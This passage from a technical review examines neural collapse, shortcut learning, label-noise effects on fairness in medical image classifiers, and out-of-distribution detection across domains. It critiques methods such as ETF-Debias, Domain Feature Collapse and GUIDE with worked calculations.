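The supplement describes the synthetic test sets as half aligned and half conflicting, but this doesn't fit the results. A network that classified nearly all the aligned images correctly would score about 50% or more on such a set, yet a network with ordinary training scored 17.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Nam and colleagues got 17.9% on a test set that paired every object equally often with every kind of damage, so that about 90% of the images were conflicting. Wang and colleagues probably used a similar set. Their test sets for the three real datasets contain only conflicting images.

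ETF-Debias had the highest accuracy in 15 of the 16 settings. The exception was Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, where it scored 82.0% and the best alternative scored 83.3%. It led by only 0.1 points on that dataset at 2% and 5%, but by 3.0 to 6.6 points on Biased FFHQ.

The comparison favours ETF-Debias in one respect, because it uses the cue's value for every training image and three of the six alternatives don't. One of these is the method from *Learning from Failure*, which trains two networks together. The first concentrates on images it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the cue. The second gives each image the weight

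L_1 / (L_1 + L_2),

where L_1 and L_2 are the losses of the two networks on that image. A conflicting image with losses of 4 and 1 gets a weight of 0.8, while an aligned image with losses of 0.01 and 0.2 gets about 0.05. With 0.5% conflicting images, this raised accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 17.1% to 31.0% without any cue labels. An improved version was the strongest alternative on Biased FFHQ at every ratio.

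Wang and colleagues say their method adds no training overhead, but it requires knowing in advance which attribute is misleading and what values it can take, and labeling each training image with its value. The additional loss also uses the class outputs to predict the cue, so each cue value must correspond to a class. With these cue labels, one could simply balance the groups or retrain the last layer on balanced data, but neither is among the six alternatives.

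Replacing the simplex with random vectors of the same dimension severely lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for the simplex geometry. The size of the effect is surprising, because ten random vectors in 64 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so a linear layer could identify the cue from them too. A difference in vector length might explain some of the drop.

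### A proof for a small network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a network can learn an easy cue first and that the cue then suppresses learning of the true rule. Each input has d coordinates, all equal to +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x_1 x_2,

which is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they match. This rule is called exclusive or, or XOR. The third coordinate is the cue, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ, and the remaining coordinates are noise.

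The cue is easier because the network can use it on its own. The average of y x_3 is 1 − 2λ, while the averages of y x_1 and y x_2 are both zero, so neither of the first two coordinates helps until the network combines them.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss, with a new batch of examples at every step. The theorem requires large batches, small initial weights and λ much smaller than 1/log d. As d grows, accuracy after about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, tends to 100% on examples that match the cue and to 0% on those that conflict with it. Without the cue, that much training is enough to learn XOR.

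In the proof, the cue's weight in each neuron soon takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight and then grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but their initial push from the gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d. Before they can catch up, the network already classifies the majority examples confidently, so the gradients from those examples are tiny and further learning of XOR is suppressed.

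The cue's weight changes at a rate proportional to

1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^{−γ}),

where γ is the average margin that the cue provides. Growth stops when γ reaches γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), at which point the network gives the label suggested by the cue a probability of 1 − λ. The two groups then pull equally hard in opposite directions on the cue, but in the same direction on XOR. ETF-Debias aims for a similar balance from the start of training.

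For a simplified model with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how long XOR takes to overtake the cue from this balance point. If its weight starts at w_0, the time is

log(√γ* / w_0) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*).

With w_0 = 0.001, this gives 27 units of time for λ = 0.05 and 147 for λ = 0.005. With a tenth as many conflicting examples, recovery therefore takes more than five times as long. The theorem requires λ to shrink as d grows, so that training ends before this recovery can happen.

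In simulations with a large enough constant λ, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups perfectly. It used different neurons for XOR and for the cue, and retained the cue. Qiu and colleagues also observed separate groups of neurons, and found that last-layer retraining works mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons that respond to the cue.

The theorem supports the account of the first 60 epochs on Corrupted CIFAR-10 better than that of the later stall. An image classifier can memorise a fixed set of conflicting examples, but the network in the theorem cannot, because it is trained on new examples at every step. The theorem's network still misclassifies almost all conflicting examples at the end of training, so it never reaches the terminal phase. The proof covers only two-layer networks, ±1 inputs and a single cue, whereas photographs can contain several cues of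 different difficulty.

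## Medical images with mislabelled patients in one group

In Waterbirds and Corrupted CIFAR-10, the labels are correct even though a cue is misleading, so moving every example to its class mean would group it with the correct class. Medical datasets can also contain wrong labels, and the errors may mostly affect one group of patients. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, some sick women enter the training set labelled as healthy. Full collapse would merge women with men within each labelled class, but it would also place those sick women at the same point as healthy patients.

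Mouheb, Elbatel and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification*, added such errors on purpose to PAPILA (420 photographs of the back of the eye), HAM10000 (9,958 images of skin lesions) and CheXpert (127,118 chest X-rays). They reduced each task to sick or healthy. They divided the patients by sex and by age in the first two datasets, and by sex and by race in CheXpert. For each of these six divisions, they took one group (women, patients aged 60 or over, or non-white patients) and relabelled a random 25% of its sick images as healthy in the training and validation data. They left the test labels unchanged.

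For every combination, they trained ResNet34 networks on the altered labels and on the original ones, with ten random seeds each. They compared networks trained for 200 epochs with networks stopped early, once the validation loss had not improved for 10 epochs.

### How clearly an image shows the group

The relabelling procedure comes from Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They argued that the damage depends on how easily a network can recognise the group. The probability that an image x has the label "sick" is

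p(sick | x) = Σ_a p(sick | x, a) p(a | x),

where a runs over the groups. In CheXpert, women make up about 41% of the sick patients. If a quarter of the sick women have the wrong label, a network that recognises sex should give a clearly sick woman a probability of 0.75 and a clearly sick man a probability of 1. A network that cannot recognise sex should give both about 0.90. The harm therefore falls on the mislabelled group when the groups are easy to separate, and spreads thinly over everyone when they are not.

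To measure separability, Jones and colleagues trained networks to predict the group and computed the AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in PAPILA to 0.986 for sex in MIMIC, another collection of chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose accuracy, while the other group mostly did not.

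They also fitted linear probes to the features. In networks trained on wrong labels, the more information the images held about the group, the more the features held. Networks trained on clean labels showed no significant relationship between the two. Wrong labels in one group evidently lead a network to represent the group.

### First near the sick mean, then near the healthy one

Mouheb and colleagues split NC1 by group. For a group a with n_a images, they consider

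S_a = (1/n_a) Σ_i ‖h_i − μ_{y_i}‖,

where μ_{y_i} is the mean of the class that matches the image's recorded label. All groups in a class share this mean, so full collapse requires S_a to reach zero for every group. For a mislabelled sick woman, it requires her feature to reach the healthy mean.

They expected this to happen in two phases. A network first fits the correct labels, and since the mislabelled images look like those of other sick patients, their features start near the sick mean. Later the network memorises the wrong labels and moves these features to the healthy mean.

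In experiments on simpler data, networks also learn the true classes before they memorise the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST with wrong labels on 20% of the digits. After 5 epochs, it still predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. It had memorised half of the wrong labels by about epoch 18 and 90% by epoch 44. Test accuracy peaked at 97.3% around epoch 6 and ended at 85.5% after 200 epochs. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives these two stages mathematically for a two-layer convolutional network.

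However, networks can fit wrong labels before right ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this for networks learning modular arithmetic, and for a three-layer network on MNIST when every training step used the whole dataset. Mouheb and colleagues used batches of 32 or 256 images, so the usual order, with right labels fitted first, is more plausible for their networks.

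The same 25% error rate affects the six combinations very differently. The table below uses the published group sizes. Its last column gives the NC1 statistic in an idealised first phase, where all correctly labelled images have collapsed and the mislabelled ones lie at the sick mean.

| Dataset and attribute | Mislabelled group | Share of all images | Share of "healthy" labels that are wrong | NC1 in the idealised first phase |
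| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAPILA, sex | women | 3.1% | 3.8% | 0.06 |
| PAPILA, age | 60 or over | 4.5% | 5.4% | 0.10 |
| HAM10000, sex | women | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| HAM10000, age | 60 or over | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.04 |
| CheXpert, sex | women | 9.4% | 52% | 0.39 |
| CheXpert, race | non-white | 5.0% | 37% | 0.16 |

About 91% of the CheXpert images show sick patients, so even a modest number of relabelled women outnumbers the truly healthy patients. This fits the measured curves, in which wrong labels raised NC1 early in training and slowed its fall, most of all in CheXpert.

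### Group information after 200 epochs

By the end of training, NC1 on the training images was close to zero in all six combinations, with or without wrong labels. Mouheb and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the features of the networks trained on wrong labels. After early stopping, the features contained nearly as much group information as the images. After 200 epochs, the probes recovered less information about race in CheXpert but still identified sex there with a high AUC.

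Mouheb and colleagues attribute the remaining information to incomplete collapse, but their choice of statistic is another likely reason. Their supplement, *Appendix for Fairness of Neural Collapse*, defines NC1 with the pseudo-inverse, which misses any difference between the sexes that is perpendicular to the line between the two class means. The supplement's training settings also don't list weight decay, which would shrink such a difference.

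Even perfect collapse would leave some group information, because the altered labels depend on the group. In CheXpert, 32% of women have the label "healthy" after the alteration, compared with 8% of men. If every training image lay at the point for its recorded label, a probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.62, versus 0.50 with the original labels.

### Test performance

Mouheb and colleagues measured test performance with the F1 score,

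F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the sick patients that the network finds, FP the healthy patients it calls sick and FN the sick patients it misses. After early stopping, wrong labels made no significant difference to most groups. The exceptions were men in PAPILA and non-white patients in CheXpert. After 200 epochs, the mislabelled group scored lower than under clean training in all six combinations, and the other group scored lower in four. (The paper's abstract speaks of a drop in all subgroups, which overstates this.)

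Long training therefore also harmed groups that Jones and colleagues had found hard to separate, such as women in PAPILA. Memorisation can explain the difference. A network that gives clearly sick women a 0.75 probability of being sick still classifies them as sick. But suppose a network has memorised every label and treats each new image like the most similar training image. If it matched sick women only with other sick women, it would call about a quarter of them healthy. If it ignored sex when matching, it would miss about 10% of the sick patients of each sex.

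PAPILA has only 84 test images, about two of which show sick patients under 60, so one image can greatly change that group's F1. In CheXpert, a network that labels every patient sick gets an F1 of about 0.955. A lower score mainly reflects missed sick patients and is a poor measure of how well the network recognises healthy ones.

### Why memorised labels scatter new images

Wrong labels also raised NC1 on the test images of every group, particularly in the smaller datasets. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, had studied this effect without dividing classes into groups. They trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels with random ones. They measured memorisation by taking the distance from the features of each image given a random label to the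 mean test features of its true class, and adding up these distances. The square root of NC1 on test images rose roughly linearly with memorisation until memorisation became large.

They suggest that memorising an image requires the network to send similar inputs to distant points, which makes it less consistent on new inputs. Their model builds this in as a constraint. Let h_1 and h_2 be the means of two classes, u the point for images of class 1 with the label of class 2, η the noise level and r the spread of correctly labelled images. The constraint is

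η‖h_1 − u‖ ≤ C r / ‖h_1 − h_2‖,

with C a constant. Moving the mislabelled images all the way to h_2 requires a spread of at least η‖h_1 − h_2‖²/C, so twice as many wrong labels require twice the spread. The straight-line relationship is an assumption taken from the experiments, and the model covers only two classes.

The model also assumes that the network memorises only wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a real network can memorise correctly labelled images too, which reduces their spread in the training data but not in new data. This would explain why NC1 in the medical networks was near zero on training images but higher on test images than it was under clean training.

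Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of losses helps separate the effects of memorisation and collapse. Label smoothing replaces training targets of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. They proved that, in an unconstrained features model with non-negative features, the best solution under label smoothing is still fully collapsed. In their experiments, though, label smoothing led to less memorisation than ordinary cross-entropy at the same noise level, and to higher test accuracy in almost every setting. Wrong labels can therefore do more harm under one loss than under another, even when both losses favour collapse.

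### Lost information or a shifted threshold

A group's F1 can fall because its scores have shifted relative to the threshold that all groups share, even if the network can still distinguish sick from healthy patients.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found a large effect of this kind in mammograms. They trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue after relabelling some dense images from one manufacturer's scanners as not dense. The errors affected 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories. In one experiment the manufacturer was Hologic, which supplied 89% of the images. The network found 91.5% of the dense Hologic images when trained on clean labels. When trained on the wrong labels, it found 89.8% if the researchers set the threshold on clean validation data, but only 51.8% if the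 validation labels had the same errors. Most of the drop therefore came from setting the threshold on mislabelled validation data.

Label errors in a smaller manufacturer's images mainly shifted that manufacturer's features, and a clean validation set did not solve the problem. For Fujifilm, which accounted for 2.7% of the images, the share found fell from 0.923 to 0.750 because the much larger Hologic group determined the common threshold. These networks trained for at most 10 epochs at a low learning rate, so the results probably describe networks that had not yet memorised much.

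Threshold effects are also common without added label errors. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on frozen features from nine public networks. None had a significant race difference in AUC for detecting disease within either of two hospitals. But false-alarm rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. A hospital could reduce such a gap by adjusting thresholds, without retraining.

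Neither of these studies measured collapse. Mouheb and colleagues did, but they reported F1 and NC1 for each group, and both can get worse when a whole group shifts. The AUC for disease within each group, before and after memorisation, would show how much information the networks lost.

### Does collapse make a classifier fairer?

The case for removing group information starts from the idea that a network cannot treat two groups differently if their features are the same. In the CheXpert calculation, hiding sex raises a sick woman's probability from 0.75 to 0.90 but lowers a sick man's from 1 to 0.90. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, prove that if the test data have the same biases as the training data, removing group information that the network would otherwise use must discard something useful for prediction. Removing it can help only if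 the bias is absent from the test data, as when researchers add errors to the training labels alone.

Lu, Chai and Wang (2024), in *Neural Collapse-Inspired Debiased Representation Learning for Min-Max Fairness*, encouraged groups to merge, using datasets without added label errors. Min-max fairness means making accuracy on the worst-off group as high as possible. They first trained ordinary networks to 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds and examined the test features. The mean features of the two rare groups, land birds on water and water birds on land, pointed in more similar directions than those of the two common groups, so the classes were less distinct in the rare groups.

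Lu and colleagues also conclude that the class means did not form a simplex, because the cosine between them stayed far above −1. This doesn't follow, because they did not subtract the global mean. The final features of a ResNet-50 are never negative, so without that subtraction the cosine could not have fallen below 0. This problem does not affect the comparison between rare and common groups.

Their method fixes the last layer's weight vectors in the directions of the majority groups' means, gives every group equal weight in the loss and penalises the distance between group means within a class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 81.4% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 28.0% to 61.2% on a set of skin lesion images, although the last figure varied widely between runs. The distance penalty contributed little to these gains. On Waterbirds, equal weighting alone reached 87.5%, and adding the penalty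 to the other two parts raised accuracy only from 89.6% to 90.2%.

When labels are wrong, the evidence favours the opposite view, that collapse does harm because the network has to memorise the errors to reach it. In most groups, the same errors did little damage before the network had memorised them. Networks trained on clean labels for 200 epochs also collapsed but did better, so collapse alone cannot explain the lower scores. In the most direct test of the fairness argument, CheXpert split by race, the late features held less information about race, but test performance still differed between the groups. Mouheb and colleagues suggest that the class means stayed closer to the white majority.

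This evidence is still indirect, because memorisation, collapse and training time all increased together. It also doesn't show whether collapse on clean labels makes medical classifiers fairer. Mouheb and colleagues compared networks trained on wrong labels with networks trained on clean labels at each stage, but did not report whether the gaps between groups narrowed as the clean-label networks collapsed.

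If one group's labels are unreliable, keeping the group information may be more useful than removing it. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied networks that outline objects such as skin lesions, and found that biased outlines in one group made the groups easier to separate in the features. Their method gives the network each image's group during training, so it can learn a separate outlining style for each group. At test time, the network applies the more reliable group's style to every image. This requires knowing which group has the better labels. An automatic version picks the group with the lower loss in the first five epochs, but a low loss may only mean that the group's images are easier.

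## Training on one domain or on several

Many classifiers are trained on only one kind of image. A network trained only on microscope images of colon tissue will still assign a tissue type to a satellite photograph. Engineers can add a detector, a rule that uses the network's features or scores to flag unfamiliar inputs. The detector can work only if unfamiliar images get different features from familiar ones, and no training label requires the network to give them different features.

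Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training on a single domain removes the necessary information. Their benchmark, Domain Bench, has 11 single-domain datasets, covering subjects such as colon tissue, satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses. They trained on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset and tested on two kinds of unfamiliar input: the held-out classes, and images from eight other datasets, such as MNIST digits, textures and chest X-rays.

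The main metric is FPR@95, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the detector's threshold is set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector scores 0% and random guessing scores 95%. The paper's abstract gives a score of 53% for a medical network tested on MNIST, but in the detailed results 53.0% is the colon network's average over all eight foreign datasets. Its score on MNIST alone is 38.2%, so catching 95% of the digits would mean rejecting 38% of the colon images as well.

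Those figures come from the simplest detector, which flags an image if its highest class probability is low. The table compares it with two detectors that use the features. One measures the distance to the nearest training features, and the other measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which counts distance in each direction relative to the spread of familiar images there. The scores are averages over ten datasets for a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights:

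| Detector | FPR@95, held-out classes | FPR@95, foreign images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours with domain filter | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Nearest neighbours in frozen DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |

Yang, Kar and colleagues propose a domain filter as a remedy. The filter uses DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on a wide range of images. It measures the distance in DINOv2's features from a new image to its 50th nearest training image, and rejects the new image if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training images. The remaining images go to an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's own features. By design, the filter rejects about 1% of familiar images. It also works poorly if the training set contains outliers. In the rock dataset,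 which the averages leave out, outliers such as a marble countertop raised the threshold so much that FPR@95 fell only from 61.8% to 52.5%.

The filter's success is weak evidence for the theory, because a second model with better features would help no matter why the first one failed. A comparison within DINOv2 is more informative. Fine-tuning it on the single-domain labels improved the nearest-neighbour score on held-out classes from 79.7% to 61.9% (lower is better), but worsened the score on foreign images from 0.9% to 25.4%. Supervised training therefore made foreign images harder to detect, but the experiment doesn't show that having only one domain was the cause, because it had no matching run on labels from several domains.

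### A domain that never varies

The theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse* models an image as class features x_y, which determine the label y, and domain features x_d, which are independent of x_y. The network's representation z keeps all the information about the label and as little else as possible. Under these conditions, I(x_d; z) = 0, where the mutual information I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

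The conclusion has a shorter proof than the published one. If z contains nothing beyond what the label requires, the label determines z. The label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, so z is also independent of x_d. The theorem therefore adds little to its assumption that the network keeps only the label. Exact neural collapse has the same consequence for training images, since every image of a class maps to the same point.

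The argument doesn't require the domain to be constant. It would apply equally to a network trained on photographs and sketches, provided that each class had the same mix of both. If the domain is constant, the result is even simpler, because the domain label has no uncertainty in the training data and so no representation can contain any information about it. This is true even of the raw pixels, although anyone can use them to tell a digit from a tissue sample.

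The theorem describes only the training distribution, but detection depends on how the network responds to images from outside it. Suppose every training input has the form (c, 0), where c identifies the class and the second coordinate indicates the domain. A network that outputs both coordinates contains the same information about the training data as one that outputs only c. But given an input (c, 5) from another domain, only the first network produces an obviously unusual feature.

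Regularisation gives a better reason to expect the second kind of network. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, shows for a linear model that responding to a direction unrelated to the label increases the weight penalty without reducing the loss, so the best solution ignores that direction. With the learning rate, momentum and weight decay used for the colon dataset, a weight that received no gradient from the loss would shrink to about a millionth of its initial size over 300 epochs. But real networks have few such weights, because a filter that detects edges in tissue also responds to edges in digits.

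For partial collapse, Yang, Kar and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a quantity from limited information. If familiar and foreign images are equally common, the error rate e of any detector satisfies

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I,

where I is the information, in bits, that the features contain about whether an image is foreign. With 0.1 bits the error rate is at least 32%, and an error rate of 5% requires at least 0.71 bits. This I refers to a mixture of familiar and foreign images, so it isn't the quantity that the theorem sets to zero.

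Under the inequality, good detection proves that the features contain domain information, but a detector may perform poorly only because it doesn't use that information, as the researchers acknowledge. Their results suggest that this happened often. On the kidney tissue dataset, FPR@95 for foreign images was 76.6% with the highest class probability and 3.8% with the Mahalanobis distance, although both detectors used the same network. The domain information was evidently still in the features, in directions that hardly affect the class scores.

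### Directions outside the class subspace

*Beyond the Class Subspace* describes how training concentrates the variance of the features in the class subspace, the few directions along which the class means differ. If foreign images also vary little outside this subspace and look like familiar images within it, methods based on distances or class scores will miss them.

The choice of distance affects how easily a foreign image can be detected. Suppose familiar features vary by about 1 inside the class subspace and by 0.01 outside it, and a foreign image has an offset of 0.2 outside it. The offset increases an ordinary distance of 1 to only √1.04, or about 1.02, but in Mahalanobis distance it counts as 20 standard deviations. This detector's performance therefore depends on how quickly foreign offsets shrink compared with familiar scatter. On the six datasets that the researchers classify as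 severely collapsed, foreign images still had more energy outside the class subspace than familiar ones in 28 of 30 training splits.

To restore these directions, the researchers use DINOv2 as a teacher during training:

1. They compute the teacher's feature for each training image and remove the part that lies along differences between the teacher's class means.
2. They attach a small extra network to the classifier's features and train it to predict the direction of what remains. The total loss is the usual cross-entropy plus one minus the cosine between the prediction and its target.
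3. After training, they discard both the teacher and the extra network.

Averaged over eight datasets, this lowered a ResNet-50's FPR@95 on foreign images from 25.6% to 13.9% with the Mahalanobis distance and from 51.3% to 42.2% with the highest class probability. On held-out classes, FPR@95 with the Mahalanobis distance fell from 70.1% to 59.1%. The method helped much less when the classifier was itself a DINOv2 model, lowering FPR@95 on foreign images only from 22.3% to 21.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. The ResNet-50 may have learned more than domain information from the teacher, since its classification accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food, though it fell by 4.1 on yoga poses.

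If collapse were the main reason for poor detection, we would expect the most collapsed networks to be the worst detectors. The two papers used nearly the same training recipe, so their results can be combined to check:

| Dataset | Within-class share of feature variance | Classification accuracy | FPR@95 on foreign images, Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colon tissue | 0.9% | 99.7% | 12.5% |
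| Food | 2.0% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| Clothing | 2.8% | 98.4% | 6.3% |
| Satellite images | 6.5% | 99.3% | 13.7% |
| Kidney tissue | 7.2% | 78.9% | 3.8% |
| Yoga poses | 65.1% | 84.8% | 36.9% |
| Waste | 77.2% | 90.0% | 13.9% |
| Rocks | 89.5% | 66.5% | 44.2% |

The results don't support the expectation that more severe collapse predicts failure. The rock network is the least collapsed but has the second-worst detection score, while four of the five most collapsed networks score below 14%. The two least accurate classifiers have the two worst scores. The eight datasets differ in many other ways, so these results can't rule out an effect of collapse.

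### Tighter clusters and unfamiliar inputs

Experiments that change how tightly classes cluster on a fixed dataset give mixed results. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each feature and the centre of its class. To detect unfamiliar images, Ray combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other signals. CenterLoss raised classification accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but lowered the average detection AUC from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

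The difference is small and comes from one random seed. The version with CenterLoss averaged an AUC of 0.934 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so chance could account for much of the gap. The detector had also trained on two of the three kinds of unfamiliar image in the test, street numbers and random noise. Supervised contrastive learning, which also favours tight classes, did worse than cross-entropy on foreign images in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, with a Mahalanobis score of 32.0% compared with 25.6%.

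Harun and colleagues found the opposite relationship across the layers of their VGG17, where stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77), though the layers also differ in other ways. Their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. This reverses the roles of familiar and unfamiliar images in the measure above, so the two sets of error rates are not comparable.

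Collapse can help detect unfamiliar images if only the familiar ones gather at the corners of the simplex. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, observed that familiar features lie closer to the classifier's weight vectors and further from the origin than unfamiliar ones, and built a detector on both properties. But on Domain Bench the detector averaged 36.1% on foreign images, barely better than the highest class probability. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes a similar failure on unfamiliar images with simple structure to the concentration of variance. The usual collapse measures cannot show whether collapse helps or harms detection, because they describe only familiar images.

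### Domains inside a class

When the training data covers several domains, each class contains a visible subgroup for each domain, such as photographs and sketches of dogs. The network can classify both as dogs without giving them the same feature. As with other subgroups, only regularisation removes an offset between their features that is perpendicular to the weight vectors, and some standard training recipes use very little regularisation. For example, the default settings of DomainBed, a common test suite for generalising to new domains, use no weight decay and about 5,000 training steps.

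Networks often start with a strong domain structure too. Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, clustered the features of six pretrained models and measured how well the clusters matched domains and classes. Their score, normalised mutual information, is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels with Stable Diffusion, an image generator:

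| Dataset | ResNet-50: domain | ResNet-50: class | Stable Diffusion: domain | Stable Diffusion: class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| OfficeHome (art, clip art, products, photos) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
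| DomainNet (six styles) | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Even the ResNet-50, trained only to recognise objects, grouped PACS and DomainNet images more by style than by object. On OfficeHome, object class mattered more than style. These models had not yet trained on the datasets' own labels, so the scores measure the structure at the start of fine-tuning, not how much of it would survive into the terminal phase. The hidden classes in merged CIFAR-10 suggest that visibly different subgroups can stay separate for a long time, but that experiment did not involve domains.

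### One simplex for every environment

Domain structure becomes a problem when the classifier relies on it and the domain then changes. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* links the resulting loss of accuracy to how well each image's feature aligns with the weight vector of its class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature Alignment for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, try to achieve this alignment during training, using data from several environments that differ in how strongly the background correlates with the label.

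The method fixes one simplex for all environments and learns a mask that divides each image into a part to keep and a part to discard. In every environment, the kept part of a dog image must produce a feature that points to the same "dog" corner of the simplex. A final classifier then trains on the kept parts alone. If the environments are unknown, the method trains one model per provisional environment on the discarded parts, moves each image to the environment whose model gives the image's correct label the highest probability, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

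The loss for learning the mask also adds γ log n to the score of each class, where n is the number of images of that class in the environment and γ is a setting. Suppose an environment contains 900 images of dogs and 100 of cats. With γ = 1, a feature that favours neither class already gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. The feature therefore doesn't need to encode that dogs are common there, much as the cue vectors in ETF-Debias reduce the need to learn a shortcut.

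Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on environments in which the link between background and label had changed:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 16 other methods | Shared simplex, known environments | Shared simplex, unknown environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ColoredMNIST | 51.5% | 60.3% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| ColoredCOCO | 45.4% | 51.5% | 58.0% | 56.9% |
| COCOPlaces | 20.1% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
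| NICO | 73.6% | 78.2% | 85.4% | 85.9% |

The simplex accounts for only a small part of these large gains. When the researchers instead learned the mask with two older methods for finding stable features, the better one reached 64.4% on ColoredMNIST, 56.0% on ColoredCOCO and 32.2% on COCOPlaces. The simplex added 1.1 to 2.0 points. The researchers also chose the best model using held-out images from the test environment, which would not be available for a truly new domain.

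### Adding the domain back

Thomas and Ghadiyaram take the opposite approach and give the classifier extra information about the domain. Their method, GUIDE, clusters the training images by their features in a frozen diffusion model and treats the clusters as domains. It maps the centre of each image's cluster into the classifier's feature space and joins the result to the image's ordinary feature. For an image from a new domain, GUIDE uses the centre of the nearest existing cluster.

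On five DomainBed datasets, with one domain held out for testing each time, average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.3%. The gain was largest on the wildlife camera images, from 47.0% to 51.3%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the better of two diffusion models for each dataset and the number of clusters with the best test accuracy. In a control experiment on OfficeHome, forming the clusters from the true domain labels beat the strongest baseline by 3 points. On PACS, joining the cluster centres raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while joining each image's own diffusion feature instead raised it by only 1.3, so the benefit came largely from information shared across a cluster.

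How well a model separates domains explains only part of the accuracy gain. On the wildlife camera data, a masked autoencoder (a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and a second diffusion model had almost the same domain score, 0.21 and 0.22, but the autoencoder raised accuracy by 3.2 points and the diffusion model by 1.2.

A linear last layer turns the domain vector into a separate term in each class score, as it does with the cue vectors in ETF-Debias. This term doesn't depend on the object in the image, so it can only make some classes more likely than others in a given domain. This is useful if a new wildlife camera resembles an old one in both its vegetation and its animals. Suppose the visible evidence favours a coyote over a fox by 3 to 1, but foxes are nine times as common as coyotes in that kind of place. The combined odds then favour the fox by 3 to 1, which is right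 as long as those frequencies hold at the new camera.

In ColoredMNIST, the link between colour and label does not hold in the test images. Colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of images in the two training environments but in only 10% of test images, so a classifier that relied on colour alone would be right about 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. It helps to keep domain information when its link to the label holds in the new domain, and to remove it otherwise. The training images alone can't establish whether the link will hold, but if it varies between training environments, as it does for colour here, that is a warning that it may not.

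Domain information that lies perpendicular to the weight vectors can also help a detector without affecting classification. The teacher-guided networks come close to this arrangement, since they detected foreign images better and lost noticeable accuracy on only one of the eight datasets. The arrangement is less likely to hold when domain and label are correlated in training, because using the domain then helps the last layer fit the training data.

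## Language models and contexts that share a next word

A language model is also a classifier. It takes a piece of text, the context, and gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each token is a class with its own weight vector in the last layer, and its training examples are the contexts it follows. The class "bank" therefore contains contexts about money and contexts about rivers. Under full collapse, the contexts in both subgroups would have the same final feature.

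### The four missing conditions

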